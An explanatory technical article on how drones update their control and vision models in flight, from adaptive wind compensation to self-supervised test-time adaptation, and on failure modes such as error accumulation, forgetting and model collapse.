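
Pan and colleagues also flew a real drone in wind from a fan, with an attachment that raised its weight by 37%. The drone adapted within two or three updates.

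### How many parameters should change?

Altawaitan and Atanasov measured the benefit of updating in flight by comparing flights of the same model with and without updates, using their quadrotor and its 35% payload. The flights tested the effect of added weight rather than wind. The updates changed 100 numbers, about 1% of the network's weights, and reduced average position error from 13.6 to 10.7 centimetres on a figure-eight and from 13.4 to 9.9 on a circle. With updates, the drone climbed to the correct height in about seven seconds, while the version without them stayed too low.

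*Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (Kombo, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, made in front of a wall of fans. The team trained a model of a tiny quadrotor on 83 minutes of simulated flight, corrected it with 29 minutes of real flight and then froze it. In the air, three small networks learn a correction from the last five seconds of data, and the average of their outputs adjusts only the predicted velocity. The drone flew a figure-eight in steady wind and crossed the uneven wake behind a building-like obstacle. Updating the model in flight improved its predictions and helped the drone stay on course as the wind's effects moved further from what the frozen model predicted.

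Changing a whole network gives the model more freedom but makes its behaviour harder to predict. O'Connell and colleagues warned in 2022 that it could produce outputs that destabilise the drone. He, Choudhary and Shi (2024), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, answered part of this objection with a rule that updates every parameter θ:

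dθ/d*t* = −γ*J*ᵀ[*s* + Γ(*f̂* − *y*)] − λ(θ − θ₀)

*J* describes how the predicted force *f̂* changes with each parameter, and γ and Γ set the strength of the corrections. As in Neural-Fly, the rule combines tracking error, prediction error and decay, but here the decay pulls the parameters back toward θ₀, their values from training on the ground, instead of toward zero.

He and colleagues prove that the errors again shrink to a bounded size, assuming limits on the network's output and the size of its weights. They also assume that the network behaves almost linearly, with a limited error, between its present parameters and the best ones for the current wind. They argue that training on the ground makes this true for the winds in the training data. The assumption may fail in an unfamiliar storm, when the drone needs the guarantee. In real flights in changing wind, the method beat other adaptive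 controllers by 19 to 39%.

### Where a physical label helps, and where it fails

Neural-Fly calculates its training label from the measured motion and the physical model, without using the learned coefficients. If a coefficient is wrong, the predicted force differs from the next measurement a fiftieth of a second later, and the update rule starts to correct the coefficient. In contrast, a vision model that trains itself often has to use its own predictions as labels, which can reinforce its mistakes.

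Having few coefficients also helps. The predicted force is a weighted sum, so the squared prediction error is bowl-shaped, with no false low points where learning could get stuck. Engineers can also limit the damage in advance by capping ‖φ(*x*)‖ and ‖*â*‖, because the learned part can never push the drone with a force greater than their product. They have no comparable way to ensure that a vision model will still recognise a person after an update.

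All of this assumes that the sensors are right. Suppose a faulty accelerometer adds a constant error of *b* newtons to the measured force, while the drone still knows its true position. In the simplest version of Neural-Fly's equations, with one axis, one constant basis function and no decay, the estimate settles at a false wind of

*b* × *K*/(*K* + *R*)

where *K* is the strength of the controller's ordinary feedback. The tracking-error term removes part of the error, because it responds when the drone leaves its path. But if the engineers trust the force measurement and set *R* low, the drone learns nearly the whole false force. The stability proof still holds in this case. It allows for any bounded error in the measured force, and only promises that the resulting position error is bounded too.

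A false position is worse, because it affects both corrections. The drone calculates its distance from the path incorrectly and, if it derives acceleration from position, the force as well. A position error *e*(*t*) adds *m* × d²*e*/d*t*² to the label. A constant offset adds nothing, but a drift that accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared adds 1.3 newtons to the label of a 2.6-kilogram drone, as a real gust could. The effect is the same whether the drift comes from a failing receiver or from a person sending false signals. The proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that the drone measures its tracking error exactly.

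Checking the model against fresh data from the same sensors would not reveal the problem, because a steady sensor bias affects the test samples as well as the training samples. Kombo and colleagues set aside 50 of every 250 recent samples to test the learned correction. This can show that a network has fitted noise, but not that its sensors are biased.

Most of the flight results come from rooms with motion capture, in which fixed cameras measure the drone's position unusually precisely. Ren and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Altawaitan and Atanasov all used it. So did O'Connell and colleagues in the wind tunnel, where they estimate that it was precise to about one centimetre. They also flew Neural-Fly outdoors with GPS, in a breeze of up to 17 km/h, and report that the force measurements were less precise. The mean tracking error outdoors was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the 3.7 centimetres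 in the tunnel at 15.1 km/h.

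## How can a drone's vision model train itself without human labels?

A drone can check a wind model's predictions against measured forces, but it has no instrument that measures whether a dark shape in a camera image is a branch or a shadow. On the ground, people label the images used to train a vision model. In flight, the drone needs a substitute for those labels, and researchers have tried four: the model's own predictions, the confidence of those predictions, readings from another sensor, and the drone's record of its own movement. They call this self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the data or the sensors instead of a person.

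A substitute for human labels is useful as long as it is right most of the time. The methods differ in how easily a model can meet their training criterion while still making wrong predictions.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct answer for further training. Suppose an obstacle detector gives a probability of 0.70 that something is in the way. It gets this number from an internal score called the logit, *z*:

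*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a logit of 0.85. Because "obstacle" is the likelier answer, the drone takes it as the label. The usual loss is then −ln *p*, and its slope with respect to the logit is *p* − 1, or −0.30. With a step size of 1 on the logit, the update is

*z* ← 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15

and the probability rises to about 0.76. It would rise by the same amount whether or not an obstacle was there. Eight such steps on the same image take it past 0.90.

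The method also pushes the scores of similar images apart. If two nearly identical frames score 0.49 and 0.51, the drone labels the first "clear" and the second "obstacle", and a single training step moves their scores to 0.37 and 0.63.

This can still help, because a real training step changes parameters that affect every image. If fog has made the detector less confident but it still classifies nine frames in ten correctly, most steps strengthen its response to the way obstacles look in fog. It can then correctly classify some frames that it had narrowly got wrong. If it misclassifies most frames, the same steps reinforce its mistakes.

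Developers therefore often accept only predictions above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the drone would have ignored the frame in the example. In *Teaching in adverse scenes*, a study of object detection in foggy drone images, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that a fixed threshold lets in more wrong labels as training goes on, because confidence rises. Confidence also differs between kinds of object, so their threshold follows the average confidence for each kind and accounts for how much that confidence varies. They trained their detector offline, on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones, but a drone could apply a similar rule in flight.

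### Entropy minimisation

A closely related method rewards confidence without choosing a label. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Tent* as a form of test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it is asked to judge. Their loss is the entropy of the model's prediction:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *c*. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one answer, and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on damaged images were more often correct, and because heavier damage raised the entropy.

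One entropy-minimisation step of size 1 on the logit would raise the detector's probability from 0.70 to about 0.74, a little less than with a pseudo-label. The difference is larger near an even split. At 0.51, a pseudo-label moves the prediction much more than entropy minimisation, which barely changes it. Both methods raise the probability of whichever answer the model already scores higher.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a standard scale:

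*x̄* = (*x* − μ)/σ, then *x*′ = γ*x̄* + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a signal *x*, and γ and β are learned numbers that rescale and shift the result. A static model uses μ and σ from its training images, and these values may be wrong at dusk or in fog. Tent discards them and calculates new ones from the current batch of images. It then takes a gradient step to reduce the entropy, changing only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The model gives its answers before the step, so each update helps only with the next batch.

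On a benchmark of small photographs with severe artificial damage, the unadapted model misclassified 40.8% of images. Recalculating μ and σ alone reduced this to 17.3%, pseudo-labels to 15.7%, and Tent to 14.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the recalculation, which doesn't require guessing what the images show.

Tent also failed in some tests. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It did not help on new photo collections gathered by other researchers in the same way as the originals. Updating all the parameters never beat leaving the model unchanged. Across 75 combinations of damage type and severity, changes in entropy and changes in the true loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22, so a drop in entropy is weak evidence that the model has improved.

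This benchmark did not test batches of similar images, which a drone's camera can produce. Wang and colleagues shuffled their images and used batches of 64 or 128, so each batch held a mixture of subjects. A drone's camera at 30 frames per second records 64 frames in about two seconds, and they may all show the same field. The refreshed statistics would then reflect the field as well as the weather.

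Later methods are designed to be more selective about which images they use for adaptation. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that adapting on images with high-entropy predictions can reduce accuracy, and that errors may accumulate as entropy minimisation continues.

A system can also correct for a shift without a training step or any change to the model's parameters. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise 155 human actions in drone video filmed at shallow downward angles, then tested it on video filmed at steep ones. Their method, LATER, keeps a running average of the features that the network extracts from the new videos. It subtracts most of the difference between this average and the training average, but leaves alone the directions that the model learned to use for telling actions apart.

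LATER recognised 35.55% of actions from steep angles, compared with 33.94% for the best standard model tested. Part of the gain may come from LATER's different training beforehand. The models reached roughly 67% at familiar angles, so the correction closed very little of the gap.

### Labels from another sensor

A second sensor can contradict the model, which its own predictions cannot do. Suppose the drone carries a distance sensor that points the same way as the camera. Developers can set the label *y* to 1 when the sensor measures something closer than two metres, say, and to 0 otherwise. The loss is then

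*L* = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

If the detector gives a probability of 0.70 and the sensor finds an object, the probability rises to 0.76, as before. If the sensor finds nothing, the same step lowers it to 0.54. For a model that estimates distance directly, the loss can be the difference between its estimate and the sensor's measurement.

A vision model that estimates distance can be useful even to a drone with a distance sensor, because the camera can often see further. *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (2018) describes how a robot can train such a model by labelling an image with a measurement it makes later, from a different place. For example, a drone might photograph a wall from three metres away, fly forward, and detect the wall once it is within the sensor's one-metre range. Its odometry, the running estimate of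 its own movement, shows that it has travelled two metres since the photograph. The drone can now label the earlier image "obstacle at three metres".

The same paper treats an earlier drone experiment as a special case, in which a crash detector is the short-range sensor. Images from shortly before a crash received the label "obstacle nearby", and all other images received the opposite label. A crash is strong evidence of an obstacle, but collecting many such labels is expensive.

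Drone researchers have used other pairs of signals for about a decade. In *Optical-Flow based Self-Supervised Learning of Obstacle Appearance applied to MAV Landing* (2015), the labels came from optical flow in a single camera. As a drone moves, objects that stick up shift differently in the image from the ground around them. A model can use this difference to learn what such objects look like and then, in principle, recognise them before the drone moves. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) applied the approach to obstacle avoidance, using stereo vision, which measures depth with two cameras, to train a model that needs only one.

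The labels can be wrong if the sensor misreads the scene or the two views are matched incorrectly. A laser may pass through a window that the drone cannot fly through, and an odometry error attaches a correct measurement to the wrong part of the image. Relying on a second sensor also gives an attacker another way to poison the labels.

### Consistency with the drone's own motion

A drone usually has a fair estimate of how far it has moved, and its vision model's answers should change to match. Suppose the model estimates that a person is *x̂*₁ metres ahead, the drone flies *m* metres towards them, and the model then estimates *x̂*₂. If the person has stood still, the second estimate should be smaller by *m*, so the loss can be

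*L* = |*x̂*₁ − *m* − *x̂*₂|

Suppose the model estimates a distance of 2.0 metres, the drone flies 0.5 metres closer, and the model then estimates 1.8 metres. The two estimates should differ by 0.5 metres but differ by only 0.2, so the loss is 0.3. At least one estimate must be wrong, although the loss doesn't show which. Training changes the parameters to make the two estimates more consistent.

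Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If the person was at 2.0 and then 1.5 metres, a model that predicted 2.4 and 1.9 would have a loss of zero, because its constant error of 0.4 metres cancels out. The drone needs at least a few absolute positions to correct such an error.

Cereda and colleagues used a fuller version of this loss for their palm-sized person-following drone. It covers the person's position in three dimensions and the direction they face. The calculation starts at the person, goes to the drone's first position, follows the drone's recorded movement to its second position, and returns to the person. If the person stood still and both predictions were right, it ends exactly where it began. The complete loss is

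*L* = *L*(task) + λ · *L*(consistency)

with λ set to 1. The task loss is the ordinary difference between prediction and truth, and it covers only those images for which the drone knows where the person is.

Cereda and colleagues used recorded flights to test how accurately the drone has to know its own movement and the person's. When it knew both exactly, the method achieved 93% of the improvement that true labels gave. Realistic errors in the drone's odometry reduced this to 85%. The people in the recordings moved around, and when the drone also had to assume that they were standing still, training produced a model that gave the same answer for every image.

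### Fine-tuning a nano-drone with the user's help

The solution was to have the user supply some of the information that a label would, without labelling any images by hand. The user stands still at a known position, such as one metre in front of the drone and facing the camera, while the drone moves around and takes pictures. The two repeat this from several places. Because the user's position is known at the start of each round, the drone can calculate it for later images from its odometry. In the tests on recorded flights, Cereda and colleagues gave the model the true position for 32 of its 512 training images and used motion consistency for the rest.

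Using recordings of three people, the researchers compared the self-supervised method with training on true labels. When they updated the whole network, self-supervision reduced the average prediction error by 30%, from 0.61 to 0.43, while true labels reduced it by 56%, to 0.27. These errors combine metres and radians, treating one metre as equal to one radian. When they updated only the last layer, so that few parameters could change, true labels were only slightly better, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.47 for self-supervision.

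Memory limits what a drone this small can train, because to calculate gradients it normally has to store the intermediate results from every layer it updates. Cereda and colleagues compared four choices, and the table shows the working memory for each and the results of the self-supervised flights.

| Part trained | Parameters | Memory per image | Path completed | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
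| Whole network | 304,400 | 2,074 kB | 92% | 1.03 m |
| Normalisation layers | 1,000 | 604 kB | 100% | 1.00 m |
| Biases | 500 | 18 kB | 100% | 0.99 m |
| Last layer | 7,700 | 32 kB | 100% | 0.78 m |

The drone's main memory holds 8 MB, and 512 images fill 7.8 MB of it, which leaves too little room to train the whole network. Training the biases, the constants that a network adds to each layer's output, takes very little memory because their gradients do not depend on most of the intermediate results. But the drone still has to run calculations back through every layer, so training the biases takes almost as much arithmetic as training the normalisation layers.

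Training only the last layer saves memory and computation. The earlier layers never change, so the drone can process each image once as it arrives and keep just the 1,920 numbers that reach the last layer. All 512 examples then fit into about 1 MB. On the GAP9 chip, which was not yet available as a module for this drone, the half-second of training draws 38 milliwatts. A slower mode takes 0.79 seconds but draws 19 milliwatts.

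In the test flights, a person walked a set path through a six-by-six-metre arena while the drone tried to stay in front of them. Retraining only the last layer reduced horizontal position error by 26%. The other self-supervised versions improved on the untuned, simulation-trained model by 6% at most. Cereda and colleagues say these versions did worse because they couldn't estimate which way the person was facing.

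The ranking of the four choices is uncertain because the tests used one person, one room and three flights per version. The averages for the untuned model and the whole-network version also include flights that ended early. A drone that received the person's position from motion-capture cameras strayed by 0.18 metres, far less than even the best self-supervised version.

The experiment shows that a very small drone can usefully train on data it has collected itself. It does not show continuous learning, because the drone freezes the model before the mission and the model cannot adapt if the light changes halfway through. Cereda and colleagues describe their work as the first real-world demonstration of on-device learning aboard a nano-drone.

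Racing gates are an easier subject than people because they normally stay still. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026) uses geometric consistency to adapt a gate detector from simulated to real images, with data the drone collects autonomously.

### Learning depth while flying

A larger drone can keep training in flight. Hagenaars, Wu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On-Device Self-Supervised Learning of Low-Latency Monocular Depth from Only Events* with an 800-gram quadrotor that learns to judge depth as it avoids obstacles. The drone's event camera reports changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures.

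The network estimates the depth of the scene and the camera's movement. Together these predict how each point should move across the image. The training software uses the prediction to shift recent events back to a common moment. Events from the same edge then form a sharp line if the estimates are right and a blurred one if they are wrong. The main part of the loss measures this blur. A second part compares the depths predicted at neighbouring moments to keep their scale from drifting.

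The method does not need a depth sensor, but it assumes that the scene is still. It also cannot determine absolute distances, because a small movement near a close object looks the same as a large movement near a distant one. Relative depth is enough for the drone because it steers towards the part of the view that looks deepest.

Hagenaars and colleagues rewrote the loss calculation to run about 100 times faster, which made training on board possible. The drone's NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX computer processed about 30 frames per second while learning and used around 9 watts, several hundred times the power the GAP9 needs for its half-second of training. In real flights, learning on board gave more accurate depth estimates and more successful obstacle avoidance than training only beforehand.

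Hagenaars and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which another team showed that a small flapping-wing drone could learn to estimate depth on board, although it did not produce a full depth map.

### AdaptFly changes the prompts and keeps the weights

AdaptFly, a system for groups of drones, adds prompts to the vision model instead of changing its weights. Prompts are small sets of numbers that enter the network along with the image and alter its output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed AdaptFly for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, tree, building and so on.

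Each drone first checks whether its surroundings have changed. It compares the mean and standard deviation of signals in an early layer of the network with a running average from earlier images. If they differ by more than a set amount, the drone looks for a new prompt.

A drone with a powerful computer searches for the prompt itself. It runs the model on the image several times with random parts switched off and finds the 0.1% of pixels where the results are least certain. It then tries out small colour changes at those pixels. An evolutionary search keeps the candidates that work best and generates new ones around them. The aim is to find the prompt *p* that minimises

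*F*(*p*) = *H*(*f*(*x* + *p*))

where *x* is the image, *f* is the frozen model and *H* is the average entropy over all pixels. AdaptFly therefore has the same measure of success as Tent, and a confident mistake scores well on it too. The difference is that AdaptFly changes the input and leaves the network alone.

Drones with weaker computers skip the search. They calculate a short numerical description of the image and use it to pick the most similar prompts from a shared library. A ground server adds to the library by converting the prompts stronger drones discover into a format the weaker ones can use. Each converted prompt is about 24 to 32 kilobytes, so a slow link of 0.25 megabits per second could send it in about a second.

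Chen and colleagues tested AdaptFly with a model trained on street-level photographs and two collections of drone images, UAVid and VDD. The scores below measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | UAVid | VDD |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.2 | 60.3 |
| Tent | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| SVDP, an earlier prompt method | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| AdaptFly with prompts from the library | 70.2 | 65.0 |
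| AdaptFly with its own search | 73.0 | 67.5 |

Tent made almost no difference to either score. The search version of AdaptFly scored highest on both collections and raised the score for people in UAVid from 29.0 to 36.2. The library version scored slightly lower than SVDP, although the paper's text describes it as better than all earlier methods on UAVid. When the library contained a prompt converted from a search on the same kind of images, the score rose to 72.6, which supports the case for sharing.

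A search takes about 1.1 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano computer at 15 watts, which is too slow to repeat for every frame. Between searches, the drone shifts the existing prompt to follow the image's movement. Chen and colleagues also flew AdaptFly on real drones over a campus, in overcast weather and heavy rain. For those flights, they compared it with Tent only through example images, so the measured gains come from the benchmarks.

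AdaptFly is a borderline case of online learning. The model's original parameters don't change, and an operator could restore its original behaviour by deleting the prompts. But the prompts work like extra parameters that the system learns during use. They also remain in the library, so one drone's sensor data can later affect another drone's vision.

### How trackers label their own data

A visual tracker follows one object, such as a car, after someone has marked it in the first frame. In each new frame it searches near the object's last known position for the area that best matches a stored picture, called the template. The car soon looks different, because it turns or the drone climbs, so many trackers refresh the template every few frames. A simple rule is

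*T* ← (1 − α)·*T* + α·(image inside the latest predicted box)

where *T* is the template and α sets how quickly it changes. The predicted box serves as a pseudo-label, because the tracker treats whatever is inside as the target. With α at 0.1 and a refresh every ten frames, only 12% of the original template remains after 20 refreshes, or about seven seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The other 88% comes from the tracker's own predictions. If the box has slipped halfway onto the road, the template now contains road, and the next search will look for it.

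Some trackers also update the network that does the matching. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one for drones that switch between ordinary and thermal cameras to save power. A car looks very different after the switch, so a tracker may lose it. The method, TSAT, updates only the scale and shift parameters in the tracker's normalisation layers, and does so every ten frames.

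Part of TSAT's training signal comes from a test with a known answer. The tracker takes the grid of features it has extracted from the current frame and moves it by a chosen amount Δ, such as three cells right and one down. The predicted position of the target should move by the same amount, so the loss is

*L*(shift) = average of ‖(*c̃* − *c*) − Δ‖²

where *c* and *c̃* are the predicted positions before and after the move. The tracker chose Δ itself, so it knows the right answer without relying on its earlier predictions. However, a tracker that is following the wrong car can pass this test just as well.

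TSAT gets the rest of its training signal by tracking backwards. It uses the current frame to find the target in the previous one, then compares the result with the position it stored for that frame. That stored position is its own prediction, so this part of the signal does rely on a pseudo-label.

An update gate then decides which data from the two signals may change the model. The tracker maps how likely the target is to be at each position. TSAT allows an update when this map has one clear peak, and therefore low entropy, and skips it when the probability is spread out. It also ignores either signal if its loss is unusually high compared with recent losses.

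Xiao and colleagues measured precision, the share of frames in which the predicted centre was within 20 pixels of the true one. On their benchmark of drone videos, TSAT raised precision from 50.60% to 53.19%. Before the first camera switch, precision was about 91% with or without TSAT. From the switch onwards, TSAT raised it from 43.30% to 46.31%. With the two training signals but no gate, overall precision was 52.10%, so the gate accounted for about two-fifths of the total gain.

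The headline figure is somewhat favourable. It is the highest of four runs with different random seeds, which averaged 52.84%, and it uses the update interval, learning rate and gate threshold that scored best on the same benchmark. Nearly all the other settings still beat the unadapted tracker, though by less.

Xiao and colleagues also applied 13 general-purpose adaptation methods to the same tracker, and nine of them made it less precise than no adaptation at all. Tent reduced precision to 49.79%. Making a tracker more confident about its current answer doesn't necessarily help it find the right place in an image.

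Using the shift test during training on the ground and then freezing the model lowered precision to 48.95%, while using the test during tracking raised it to 51.80%. This is direct evidence that updating a model in use can improve precision even when the same training signal, applied beforehand, does not.

All of these tests ran on recorded video with a powerful desktop graphics card. The updates slowed the tracker from 106 to 73 frames per second on that card, and Xiao and colleagues say more efficient updating is a step towards running it on drones with limited computing power. They also report that TSAT may not recover if the target jumps outside the search area when the cameras switch. The gate can also accept a wrong result as reliable, because an object that looks like the target can produce a single sharp peak.

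## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

A drone that trains on its own predictions can damage its model even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a survey drone labels the ground below as water or roof, and it flies over a lake for ten minutes before returning to houses. The lake frames all look alike, so training on them can bias the model towards predicting "water". The drone may then label roofs as water and train on those labels, which reinforces the error. The model may also lose the ability to identify roofs, and in the worst case it gives every image the same label.

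### Ten minutes over a lake

When a drone hovers, circles or crosses a lake, its batches fill with a single scene, which can distort the normalisation statistics that Tent takes from each batch. For example, a signal inside the network might average 2 for water and 8 for roofs. Over a balanced set of images, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation about 3, so water is normalised to −1 and roofs to +1. Over the lake, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation perhaps 0.5, so a slightly bright patch of ripples with a value of 2.5 is normalised to +1, the same value as a roof in the balanced set.

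The training steps can do harm even when every label is right. Suppose the model gives water a probability of 0.90 over the lake and 0.10 over a roof. It correctly labels each lake frame "water", and each step raises the score for water a little. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the drone change only one parameter, a constant *b* that it adds to the water score in every image:

*b* ← *b* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)

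Here *p* is the current probability of water. With one step per frame at 30 frames per second, *b* reaches about 3 after ten minutes. The model is then 99.5% confident that the lake is water, but it would also give a roof a 70% probability of being water. The roof's probability passed 50% after about four minutes, before the drone had made a mistake. A confidence threshold would not have helped, because the model's predictions on the lake frames were confident and correct.

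A real network spreads the change over many parameters and may still separate roofs from water, so the effect could be much weaker. Results on image benchmarks suggest that it can also be severe. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small, artificially damaged photographs of ten kinds of object, ordered so that similar objects arrived together. The unadapted model classified 56.5% of the images correctly. Two well-known adaptation methods, EATA and CoTTA, classified only about 18% correctly on the first pass through the collection, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

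Grouping similar images together does less harm in some other tests. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that EATA's accuracy on damaged photographs from 1,000 categories was 47.8% with mixed images and 47.5% with similar ones grouped together. With that many categories, even a one-sided batch probably contains some variety. Drone models often have far fewer categories, such as the eight in UAVid or the seven in VDD, which brings them closer to the ten-category test. But when a model labels every pixel, each image usually contains several categories.

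### Wrong labels that confirm themselves

When the drone in the example reaches the houses, it labels the first roof "water" with 70% confidence and trains on that label. If it keeps updating at the same rate, its confidence passes 80% within ten seconds and reaches about 95% after a minute.

Hoang and colleagues studied this feedback in a simulation with two overlapping groups of numbers, one averaging 0 and the other 2. Their model assigns each new number to the likelier group, then moves its estimate *m* of that group's centre:

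*m* ← 0.95*m* + 0.05 × (average of the new numbers assigned to the group)

About 16% of the numbers fell on the wrong side of the midpoint, so the model made mistakes from the beginning. But the mistakes went equally in both directions, and the model stayed accurate. The researchers then relabelled 10% of the correct "group 2" answers as "group 0" at every step. The centre of group 0 moved towards 2, so the model assigned still more numbers to group 0, until every number was in that group. Errors that mostly go in one direction, like those after the lake, are therefore especially dangerous.

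Some evidence comes from aerial data. *APCoTTA* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label the points in airborne laser scans as roofs, trees, cars and so on. It applied seven simulated disturbances in sequence, beginning with strong sunlight, and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. On scans from a crewed aircraft, training on pseudo-labels first raised the score from 35.0 to 40.0. By the fourth disturbance, which thinned out the points, the self-trained model scored 35.9, compared with 49.6 for the unadapted one.

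Over the whole sequence, the self-trained model labelled 73.5% of points correctly, compared with 68.2% for the unadapted model, but its overlap score was lower, at 36.7 compared with 40.8. The overlap score gives every category equal weight, which suggests that the model improved on common categories while getting worse at rare ones. An operator who looked only at the share of correct points would have thought the adaptation was working.

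On the drone scans, pseudo-labels still helped, raising the average overlap score from 32.4 to 40.2. Gao and colleagues also compared Tent with a version that reset to the original model before each new disturbance. Resetting improved the average by only about half a point on either set of scans, so Tent accumulated little lasting damage over this short sequence.

Visual trackers have an additional feedback loop, because each predicted position determines where the tracker searches next. In the drone videos of Xiao and colleagues, even their own adaptive tracker was off by an average of 92 pixels in the first ten frames after a camera switch, and by 144 pixels after 120 frames or more. Several general-purpose methods made this tracker less precise, including Tent and even CoTTA, EATA, SAR and RoTTA, which were designed to be more stable.

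In *An Informative Path Planning Framework for Active Learning in UAV-based Semantic Mapping*, Rückin, Magistri and colleagues (2023) warn that self-training can reinforce a model's overconfident mistakes. They expect this to be worse in aerial mapping, where scenes vary widely and training collections are often small. They therefore have people label the images after the flight, though the drone chooses which images to collect.

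### Forgetting the houses

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes error accumulation, in which early mistakes compound, from catastrophic forgetting, in which repeated updates erase what the model learned in its original training. Over the lake, the drone sees no houses, so nothing stops the updates from changing the parameters it needs to recognise them.

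A model can forget what it has learned even without wrong labels. *LiLib* (Tran, 2026) simulated a drone that predicts how much a radio signal weakens on its way to the ground. The drone visited four kinds of area, from suburbs to high-rise districts, three times each. After every prediction it received the measured value, which was noisy but had not been tampered with.

A model that learned from only the latest 100 measurements had an average error of 11.5 decibels just after the drone entered an area for the first time. When the drone returned to a familiar area, the error was 12.3 decibels, so the earlier visit had not helped. A model that learned from all past measurements did worse over the whole mission, with an error of 10.5 decibels compared with 5.9, because it averaged the different areas together. Shaheen and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a model that adapts easily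 also forgets easily, as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Tran's solution was to store a small model for each kind of area and test the stored models when errors increased. This reduced the error to 5.7 decibels just after the drone returned to a kind of area it had flown over before. The drone could recognise when to switch models because it had measurements to compare with its predictions, which a vision model on a drone flying over houses normally does not have.

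*AcTTA* (2026) argues that forgetting gets too little attention because researchers usually measure accuracy only on the images a model is currently adapting to. The drone over the lake would score very well on that measure, regardless of what it had forgotten.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports no forgetting in a run of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, with six kinds of severe damage and no resets. When noise and blur returned after 160 batches of other damage, Tent's accuracy had risen from 74.4% to 76.4% on noisy images and was almost unchanged on blurred ones. EATA was equally stable. With 64 frames per batch, a drone filming at 30 frames per second would get through as many batches in about nine minutes. This suggests a single flight need not do lasting harm, but the test did not include a long run of similar images, such as a drone would film in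 ten minutes over a lake.

### Collapse onto a few answers

Hoang and colleagues say that a model has collapsed when it no longer gives some answers that are still correct for some images. In their main experiment, models went through the same damaged images 20 times. RoTTA, a method built for streams of similar images, started at 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. By the seventh pass it was less accurate than the unadapted model, and by the twentieth its accuracy had fallen to 29.7%. It labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles in general.

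Categories that were already similar in the original model were the most likely to merge. A drone's model might therefore confuse water with dark roofs long before it confuses water with cars.

Collapse can also be sudden. On the 1,000-category ImageNet-C, the accuracy of another method, TRIBE, declined slowly from 36.4% to 20.2% over ten passes, then fell to 3.5% over the next two. On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE looked fairly safe for 20 passes, and the risk of collapse became clear only when the researchers extended the test to 40.

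### Longer tests of the methods meant to prevent this

Before 2025, researchers had built several methods to prevent these failures. CoTTA (2022) averages predictions over altered copies of an image and resets some randomly chosen parameters to their original values. EATA (2022) learns only from samples it judges reliable and penalises changes to important parameters. NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) keep a small, balanced store of recent images so that a run of similar frames does not dominate training. SAR (2023) also filters samples and looks for parameter settings where a bad update does less damage.

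Early tests were often too short to reveal collapse. *RDumb* (2023) introduced a longer benchmark called CCC, in which one kind of image damage gradually changes into another. ETA (EATA without its penalty on weight changes) looked stable on an older test but collapsed on CCC.

Lim and colleagues reran the older methods alongside newer ones on CCC. The table shows the average percentage of images each method classified correctly. ROID (2024) repeatedly mixes the original parameters back into the model. ASR, Lim and colleagues' own method, partly resets a model when its answers become too concentrated.

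| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

EATA more than doubled accuracy at the medium level but did worse than no adaptation at the hard level. The unadapted model was almost useless at the hard level too, so those results are weak evidence of how a drone would do in ordinary haze. RoTTA and CoTTA are more worrying because they ruined a model that had been getting a third of the easy images right.

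More recent methods can fail too. PALM (2025) improved the average overlap score on Gao and colleagues' crewed-aircraft scans from 40.8 to 46.2, but in Lim and colleagues' tests its accuracy on the easy level of CCC was 1.6%. The tasks and networks differ, but a good result on a short aerial sequence doesn't guarantee that a method will stay stable over a long run.

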